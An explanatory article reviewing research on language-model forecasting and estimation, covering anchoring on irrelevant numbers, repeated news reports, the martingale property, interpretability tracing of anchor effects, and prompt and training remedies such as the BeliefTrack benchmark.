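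*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), by Lu and Zhang, found something similar with real events when it tested forecasting programs on 500 questions with known outcomes. When a program built on Qwen2.5-7B read news it had retrieved, it became slightly better at giving higher probabilities to the events that happened. But only 15 per cent of the events happened, and its average forecast rose from 33 to 49 per cent. Its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. Much of the news seems to have made events look more likely simply by discussing them.

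Other models do better with recent information. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), Yang, Mahns and colleagues tested models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on events from the prediction market Kalshi. The models' forecasts generally became more accurate as the event approached. Several leading models beat the market well in advance, but the market overtook them in the final hours because it absorbed new information faster. The models got their news from a separate search program, which may have caused some of the delay.

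### When a second report adds nothing

Once a forecaster knows that the committee has approved the bill, another article about the approval is as irrelevant as the restated facts in the bill test. A model that counted five such articles as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise its forecast from 60 to 99.7 per cent instead of 82.

Repetition is a hard case because real reports can be mistaken. If two journalists check the approval independently, the second report makes it more likely that the approval happened, so a small further rise in the forecast is justified. But if the reports are evidence about the bill only because they are evidence of the approval, no number of them can justify a forecast above 82 per cent, which is the correct forecast when the approval is certain.

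The studies of exact repetition are fairly reassuring. Zeng and Zhang's clinical model left 97 per cent of its estimates unchanged when the prompt repeated known measurements. News is harder, because a second article may look like an independent source when it only rewrites the first. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues in which models normally favoured claims from institutions over claims from individuals or social media, but this reversed once the less credible source had repeated its claim several times.

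In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang varied the number of different fabricated articles available to the forecasting program, using one, three, five or ten per question. The articles supported the same conclusion, but each could contain new false claims. Despite its title, the paper therefore didn't vary how often a model read the same fact.

One article moved the average forecast 13 points towards that conclusion, five moved it 21.5 points, and ten moved it 27. These figures don't show that the model counted one fact several times, because a forecaster that believed the articles would have good reason to keep changing its forecast as they made new claims. Adding articles also made the program more likely to find at least one, and increased the share of its reading that was false. A test of repetition would compare five rewrites of one article with five articles about separate facts.

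The study does show that the source named on an article made little difference to the program. Its forecasts shifted by an average of 21.5 points when the articles were attributed to major news agencies and 21.2 when they were attributed to obscure websites. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 distinguished strongly between reliable and random sources in Jhang's anchoring tests, but those prompts stated which source was reliable, and both models were far more capable than the program.

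Lu and Zhang's control articles come closer to being irrelevant information. They covered the question's topic in a balanced way, and adding five of them raised the average forecast by only 3.6 points. But many individual forecasts crossed 50 per cent: 30 per cent of those that had been below it rose above it, and 17 per cent of those that had been above it fell below it. Noise explains only part of this movement, because running the program twice without added articles moved about 12 per cent of forecasts across 50 per cent.

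### Forecasts that depend on earlier answers

A good forecaster's estimates also satisfy the *martingale property*, which means that the expected next forecast equals the present one:

E[next forecast | present information] = present forecast

In the committee example, the decision will raise the forecast to 81.8 per cent with a probability of 0.66 or lower it to 17.6 per cent with a probability of 0.34, so the forecast's expected value is 0.66 × 81.8 + 0.34 × 17.6, or 60 per cent. Forecasters who expect their forecast to rise on average should raise it now.

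*Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to measure how firmly a model sticks to its existing view, including on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. If an update depends only on new evidence, its direction shouldn't be predictable from the earlier estimate. If high estimates tend to rise and low ones to fall, the model may be reinforcing what it already believed. Random variation can hide this fault, because an unusually high first answer is usually followed by a lower one.

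The martingale property is a weaker requirement than steadiness under irrelevant information. A model might add 4 points to its forecast whenever a slot machine stops above 50 and subtract 4 whenever it stops below. If both results are equally likely, the model's expected forecast stays the same, so it satisfies the property even though every spin changes its forecast.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the property without adding outside information, by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row with its previous answers in view. Those answers were random draws from the model's own probabilities, so they contained no new evidence. A single draw may move an answer's probability up or down, but averaged over possible draws, that probability should stay constant.

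In one example with Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early drift violates the martingale property. The later stability is necessary for the property but doesn't prove that it holds, because individual sequences could still move in predictable ways that cancel out in the average.

Kim, Lee and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. They asked the question several times in separate conversations and included the resulting *seed answers* in the prompt before the sequence began. They also trained the model so that its probabilities early in a sequence matched those it would give later. Both methods worked on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and combining them worked best.

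The effect on accuracy suggests that the unusual task was part of the problem. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78 per cent of the time when asked normally, but only 50 per cent when it had to produce a sequence of answers. Five seed answers brought it back to 78 per cent. But seed answers didn't always improve calibration. On the same questions, the calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.20 when they were added.

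The experiment also used multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't show how a numerical forecast would change if a user kept asking for it. Researchers could test this with the same method by giving a model its own earlier forecasts and checking whether the average drifts.

### Rewording the question

Yang and colleagues checked whether Prophet Arena's results depended on the wording of the prompt. They tested five models on 100 events with the usual prompt, a shorter version, a longer one and one that another model had rewritten. GPT-5's Brier score stayed between 0.159 and 0.165, and none of the other models' scores varied by more than 0.01. They conclude that the models are robust to such changes.

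The scores show that overall accuracy was stable, but individual forecasts may still have changed. If one wording produced forecasts of 55 per cent for half the events and 65 per cent for the rest, and another wording swapped them, every forecast would change by 10 percentage points, but the two Brier scores could be identical.

The published results do allow an estimate of how much the forecasts varied, because Yang and colleagues also scored the average of the four forecasts for each event. For any set of forecasts:

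average of the Brier scores − Brier score of the averaged forecast = average variance between the forecasts

For GPT-5, the four scores average 0.1615, and the averaged forecast has a score of 0.160. The difference is 0.0015, whose square root is about 0.04, so GPT-5's forecasts for an event typically differed from their average by about 4 percentage points. The same calculation gives 4 to 6 points for the other four models. These figures are approximate because the published scores have only three decimal places. The figures also include ordinary variation between runs.

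Variation of this size would be enough to hide the 4-point shift in the slot-machine example.

### What real questions add, and what they mix together

With real forecasts, we can eventually check whether an update improved the estimate. A laboratory test can establish that a model raises its estimate of a bill's chance of passing after a committee approves it, but the outcomes of many real bills show whether the increase was the right size. The random or irrelevant parts of real news also aren't labeled, so the model has to identify them itself.

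The disadvantage of using real news is that it usually mixes relevant and irrelevant information, so testers often can't work out how much a forecast should change. An article might report a minister's resignation, which slightly reduces the chance that a bill passes, and also mention an unrelated poll and last year's inflation rate. If a model's forecast then falls by 5 percentage points, testers can't tell from the forecast alone which sentence caused the fall or how large it should have been.

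Comparing models with human forecasters only partly solves this. If the Metaculus community doesn't react to an article, it may have judged the article irrelevant, already expected the news, or not seen it yet, so a model that changes its forecast isn't necessarily wrong.

EvolveCast's prompts also changed the date when they added the news, and the passing of time is itself evidence. Suppose a bill has a 60 per cent chance of passing within twelve weeks, with the same chance each week until it passes. After four weeks without a vote, its chance of passing before the deadline is only about 46 per cent. A model that kept its estimate at 60 per cent would look steady but would be ignoring relevant information.

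A better test would keep the date fixed and run each forecast with no article, with an article about the event, and with an article from a different question. Comparing the last two would separate the model's response to evidence from its response to news in general.

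## Inside the model, and attempts to reduce the effect

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and revise that list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks process each token's list separately. An irrelevant number, such as the 85 from a slot machine, can therefore change an estimate only if attention heads carry information about it to the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the probabilities for its answer.

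### Following a number through the model

Owusu and colleagues traced this route in two Qwen and two Llama models, a base model and its instruction-tuned version from each family. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. For a question with a true answer of 27 days, for example, the anchors were 15 and 49, and the options included all three values. Each prompt began by describing a slot machine that had stopped on an anchor or, in the control, on a string of Xs. The models answered with a letter, so the researchers could read the probability of every option from the distribution over a single token.

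Their score compares the correct option with the option that matches the anchor:

m = logit(correct) − logit(anchor)

A *logit* is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so if the correct option has a probability of 20 per cent and the anchor option 5 per cent, m is ln 4, or 1.39. The effect of the slot machine's number is the value of m with the anchor minus its value in the control. A negative effect means that the number raised the anchor option's probability relative to the correct option's.

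| Model | Shift in estimate, low anchor | Shift in estimate, high anchor | Change in m, low anchor | Change in m, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11.2% | +13.4% | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | −14.1% | +20.2% | −3.69 | −7.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −3.5% | +4.2% | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | −6.3% | +2.3% | −0.78 | −1.41 |

The shifts in the estimate are percentages of the range between the lowest and highest options, which is essentially the gap between the anchors. The distance between the two shifts therefore gives a rough anchoring index of 0.25 for the base Qwen model, 0.34 for the tuned one, and 0.08 and 0.09 for the Llama models.

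Both base models already anchored, so instruction tuning did not create the tendency, although it strengthened it in Qwen. The change in m exaggerates the effect of tuning, possibly because tuned models produce more widely spaced logits. In Llama, tuning more than quadrupled the change in m after a high anchor but reduced the shift in the estimate.

A researcher can use *activation patching* to find which components carry the anchor's effect. They run the model on the control and anchored prompts and save every component's output. They then rerun the control prompt, replacing one component's output with its output from the anchored run. If m falls, that component carries some of the anchor's effect.

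Running the model separately for every connection between components would take too long, so Owusu and colleagues used *attribution patching*, which estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the difference in a component's output between the two prompts by the sensitivity of m to small changes in that output. If an output differs by 2 units and m falls by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.6. The estimate is accurate only if m changes linearly with the output, so their best method averages the sensitivity over several points between the control and the anchored prompt.

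They then checked the rankings by running the model with only the top-ranked connections (the *circuit*) at their control values and everything else at its anchored values. The measure of success, *faithfulness*, is the share of the gap in m that the circuit recovers:

f = (m with the circuit at control values − m fully anchored) / (m in the control − m fully anchored)

The best ranking of connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, averaged over circuits of different sizes, while random sets of connections scored between 0.25 and 0.33. The same method scored between 0.60 and 0.71 when applied to whole components. The anchor's effect therefore seems to depend on particular connections, and a developer couldn't remove it cleanly by switching off a few "biased" components.

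### What transfers between anchors and models

The models process low and high anchors through many of the same connections. In each model, about two thirds of the top 5 per cent of connections for one anchor were also in the top 5 per cent for the other. A circuit of this size found with one anchor also worked for the other, with an average faithfulness of 0.72 to 0.99. Developers may therefore not need separate remedies for high and low anchors.

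Circuits transferred less reliably between base and tuned models. In the base Qwen model on low anchors, the model's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 at 5 per cent, but the tuned model's circuit had only 0.29. In the tuned model, the base model's circuit overshot, recovering 1.86 times the gap. A correction that overshoots by that much would push estimates away from the anchor. Any remedy that acts on specific connections would need a new check after each round of training.

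The multiple-choice format makes it hard to tell what the circuits do. The anchor is always one of the options, so a model could favour that option because it has just seen the same number, without any change in how it represents the length of 27 days. Such copying would also explain why one circuit serves both anchors. But copying probably isn't the whole explanation, because with only two options the tuned Qwen model moved away from the anchors. A test with anchors that don't appear among the options would help distinguish copying from a change in the model's representation.

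Owusu and colleagues also didn't test relevant numbers. The connections that carry an 85 from a slot machine might also carry an 85 from a good forecasting service. If so, blocking them would stop both numbers from affecting the model's estimate.

### Tracing and attribution

Huang and colleagues used a related method, *causal tracing*, on the tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They added noise to the model's representation of selected words, then restored the original values one layer and one word at a time to see which restorations brought back the original answer. With comparison questions, restoring the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had an effect only in the layers before the middle of the model. Restoring the model's own earlier reply of "higher" or "lower" had almost no effect.

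They conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it happens in early layers. They traced only ten questions, all chosen because the model had anchored on them, so the evidence is thin. Some of the pattern may also reflect how transformers work in general. Once attention heads have copied a number's information to later tokens, restoring it at its original position no longer helps. In Owusu and colleagues' larger study, the important connections were also in the earlier layers of Llama, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later layers, so the conclusion may apply to Llama more than to language models in general.

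*Anchors in the Machine* measures how much the anchor contributes to the model's answer without looking inside the model. It divides each prompt into an opening scene, a comparison, a final question and the anchor, then tests all 16 combinations of including or omitting each part. For each answer from 0 to 100 per cent, it calculates how much adding the anchor changes the logarithm of the answer's probability, averaged over the eight combinations of the other parts. This average is the *Banzhaf value*, a measure first devised for voting power.

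The results often disagreed with the models' estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, high anchors usually raised the estimate, but the anchor's average contribution was smaller than with low anchors. This can happen because the study averages the contribution over all 101 answers, from 0 to 100 per cent. If a high anchor doubled the probability of every answer and made other text less likely, the contribution would rise but the estimate would stay the same, because the estimate depends only on how probable the answers are relative to each other. Some of the combinations are also strange prompts. The one with the anchor alone is little more than "65. 65?"

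### Whether anchoring is unavoidable

If anchoring followed necessarily from the way language models work, remedies could only reduce it. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim to prove this for models that process text in sequence. Their theorem on anchoring has two assumptions. The first is that attention weights are never negative and that at least one token gives some attention to an earlier one. The second is *causal masking*, which means that no token can attend to a later one. For an anchor a, a question q and an estimate ŷ, they conclude that:

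I(ŷ; a | q) ≥ I_min > 0

The left side is *mutual information*, which measures how much the estimate reveals about the anchor once the question is known. It is zero if changing the anchor doesn't change the distribution of estimates. In their proof, attention adds some information about the anchor to the model's representation of the question, so the answer must retain some of it.

The last step doesn't follow, because later layers can discard what earlier layers have copied. A model that always answers 50 per cent can satisfy both assumptions, yet its answers contain no information about the anchor. The assumptions also allow for a more useful model that encodes the fact that a number came from a slot machine and then doesn't use the number in its estimate.

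The size of the bound is also wrong. For a typical model, Wu and colleagues multiply 32 layers by an average attention weight of 0.05 and 2 nats of information per layer (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms) to get a minimum of 3.2 nats. But their experiment used two anchors per question, and a choice between two equally likely values contains only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so an estimate can't reveal more than that about the anchor. Wu and colleagues describe their figure as a rough estimate, but it is more than four times the maximum possible in their test.

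Even a correct proof that the mutual information is above zero wouldn't establish anchoring in any sense that matters to users, because it would also be above zero if the estimate shifted by a thousandth of a percentage point or moved away from the anchor. The argument also barely depends on causal masking, since a model that could attend in both directions would process the slot machine's number too.

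Their third theorem concerns how much computation it takes to remove the effects of order. Removing them exactly by averaging over every arrangement of n pieces of text takes n! runs, which is 40,320 for eight sentences. But every arrangement still contains the 85, so the average would still include the effect of its presence, even with the effect of its position removed.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, with 200 trials each, placing the anchor at one of eight positions in the prompt. They report anchoring rates of 38 to 51 per cent for the six models they list. A curve based on their theory explained 89 per cent of the variation between positions, compared with 81 per cent for the next best curve. This is some evidence that position matters, but anchoring in 12 models can't show that every possible model must have it.

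They also predicted that anchoring in people would be stronger by 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations when the anchor came before the background information instead of after it. They reported a difference of 0.52, but the test statistic they give for 289 participants implies about 0.76, which is outside the predicted range.

Newer measurements suggest that any unavoidable effect is too small to matter in practice. In Jhang's tests with random numbers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort had indices of 0.02 and 0.03. Both models could already answer most of the questions, but their results show that a sequential model's index can be close to zero on a set of questions even when the number remains in its context.

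### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedies to apply are instructions added to the prompt. Lou and Sun, in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tried four of them on 12 questions from a forecasting game, with 30 runs per condition. The anchors were predictions that the prompt attributed to an expert. An approximate anchoring index for each remedy is the published difference between the average answers divided by the difference between the anchors, averaged over the questions.

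| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the expert's answer | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the instructions helped noticeably, and three of the four seem to have made GPT-4o follow the hints more closely. The failure of step-by-step reasoning is understandable, because an expert's forecast is evidence and more careful reasoning may lead a model to use it. It is less understandable that telling the model to ignore the hint also failed, though the wording may have contributed to the failure. The instruction said that the hint contained "an answer from a PTF expert" (PTF is the game) just before asking the model to ignore that answer.

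A fifth remedy, tested on GPT-4, gave the model both hints together. On one question, GPT-4 answered 68 without a hint, about 61 or 76 after one hint, and 68.5 after both. This worked on the eight questions where the hints lay on either side of the original answer but failed on the other four. On one of those four, an original answer of 16 became 19.5 or 22.8 after one hint and 22 after both.

Showing both anchors therefore balances their effects without removing either. To choose a balancing number, a user would need to know roughly what the model would have answered without any anchor, and could then use that answer instead. The user could also ask twice, once with each anchor, and average the replies. For the question with the original answer of 68, the average is 68.3.

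Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of questions they counted as anchored, first for questions that asked for a comparison with the anchor, then for questions that only mentioned an irrelevant number.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B, comparison | Llama-3.1-8B, mention | Qwen2.5-7B, comparison | Qwen2.5-7B, mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
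| Instruction to think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Relevant background fact | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Second attempt at the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Further training on unanchored answers | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 27.5% |
| Contrast between a lower layer and the last | 36.7% | 38.9% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Contrast between a higher layer and the last | 38.3% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
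| Own criteria before the answer | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

The last remedy is to ask the model to work out how it would judge the quantity without a reference value, and then to answer again. This halved the share for Llama on comparison questions, the largest improvement in the table, but made both models worse when the prompt only mentioned a number. Asking a model to set aside a reference value may draw its attention to a number that would otherwise have had little effect.

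Further training was the only remedy that reduced anchoring in both models after the mere mention of a number. The gains were small, since a fall from 35.0 to 27.5 per cent is three questions out of 40. These figures may understate the effect, because Huang and colleagues kept the old results for the training questions when they calculated the overall percentages.

Adding background facts more than doubled the share of Llama's answers counted as anchored after a mere mention of a number, even though such facts should improve an estimate. For a question about plastic waste from British homes, for example, the added fact was that the country has about 27.8 million households. One possible reason for the increase is that the facts often introduce another number. Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the remedies made the estimates more accurate, or whether the models still responded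 properly to relevant evidence.

Lou and Sun also didn't test whether an instruction that stopped a model from following the expert's estimate made it ignore relevant information too. Their prompts always contained a relevant fact, such as last Sunday's temperature for a question about the coming Sunday, but they never varied that fact to see whether the answers changed.

### Training without rewarding stubbornness

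The same problem is more serious in training, because a model will learn whatever the reward favours. Suppose a developer penalises only the squared shift in a model's estimate after it sees a slot machine's number. A model that keeps its estimate for the Canadian bill at 60 per cent whatever happens has a penalty of 0, while one that moves to 61 after the slot machine's number and to 80 after the committee approves the bill has a penalty of 1. Training would therefore favour the model that ignores the committee's approval.

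Adding the squared error after the committee's approval, when the correct estimate is 82, reverses the models' ranking. The stubborn model's penalty becomes 22², or 484, and the other model's becomes 1 + 2², or 5. The training in *From Drift to Coherence* has a similar weakness when used alone, since a model that never learned from evidence could also keep its probabilities constant when no evidence arrived. Changing the answer format carries the same risk. Jhang's request for five estimates made some small models respond much less to relevant sentences.

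In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on both requirements. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, contains two kinds of puzzle in which a program can work out exactly which hypotheses remain possible. In one, the model has to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. If the program labels 3, 8, 1 as fitting the rule, "ascending order" is ruled out and "sum greater than 10" remains possible. If the program later corrects the label to "doesn't fit", the model has to restore the first hypothesis and drop the second. In the other puzzle, the model has to work out which fault in an electrical circuit could explain a series of readings.

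The benchmark counts three kinds of failure. A model fails to stay if its list of hypotheses becomes wrong after redundant evidence, and fails to update if the list is wrong after a correction. It fails to isolate if its list is right without irrelevant text but wrong when that text is added. The irrelevant text uses flattery, appeals to authority, time pressure or emotional pressure.

Xu and colleagues used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward is the number of hypotheses that appear in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct list is A and B, and the model answers A, B and C, it receives 2/3. The training examples required either staying or updating, and contained no irrelevant text. The table shows the failure rates of Qwen3.5-9B,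 including those with a prompt that explained how to track the evidence.

| Method | Puzzle in the test | Fails to stay | Fails to update | Fails to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Rules | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Prompt | Rules | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Training on rules | Rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
| No remedy | Circuits | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| Prompt | Circuits | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
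| Training on rules | Circuits | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |

The trained model became steadier under irrelevant information and more responsive to corrections, even on the circuit puzzles it had not trained on. Never changing its list can't explain the improvement, because the model would then fail every correction. Its scores on two general tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed.

The fall in failures to isolate is harder to interpret, because a puzzle counts as failed if the model fails in any one of several repeated runs, and the score has no noise floor. Suppose a model gets each list right 80 per cent of the time, with or without irrelevant text. In a single pair of runs, it would be right without the text and wrong with it 16 per cent of the time. Over four pairs, it would fail at least once about 50 per cent of the time, even though the text had no effect. If training raised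 its accuracy to 98 per cent, that figure would fall to about 8 per cent. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from greater accuracy. The text did have some effect, though, since appeals to authority caused more failures than pressure did.

Xu and colleagues also tried *activation steering*, which alters a model's internal numbers while it runs, without retraining it. This reduced failures by an average of 46.1 per cent across the two puzzles, compared with 70.9 per cent for reinforcement learning. Steering is quicker to apply, but making a model hold its answers more firmly could also make it slower to accept a correction. An average over different kinds of failure can hide this, so testers need the rate for each kind.

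BeliefTrack's answers are lists of hypotheses, so its results may not carry over to probabilities. But the same kind of reward would work for numerical estimates wherever Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. In Albertazzi and colleagues' urn problems, for instance, a coloured ball should move the estimate by a known amount and a white ball should leave it unchanged. A developer could reward a model for coming close to the correct probability after each draw and then test it on bills and slot machines.
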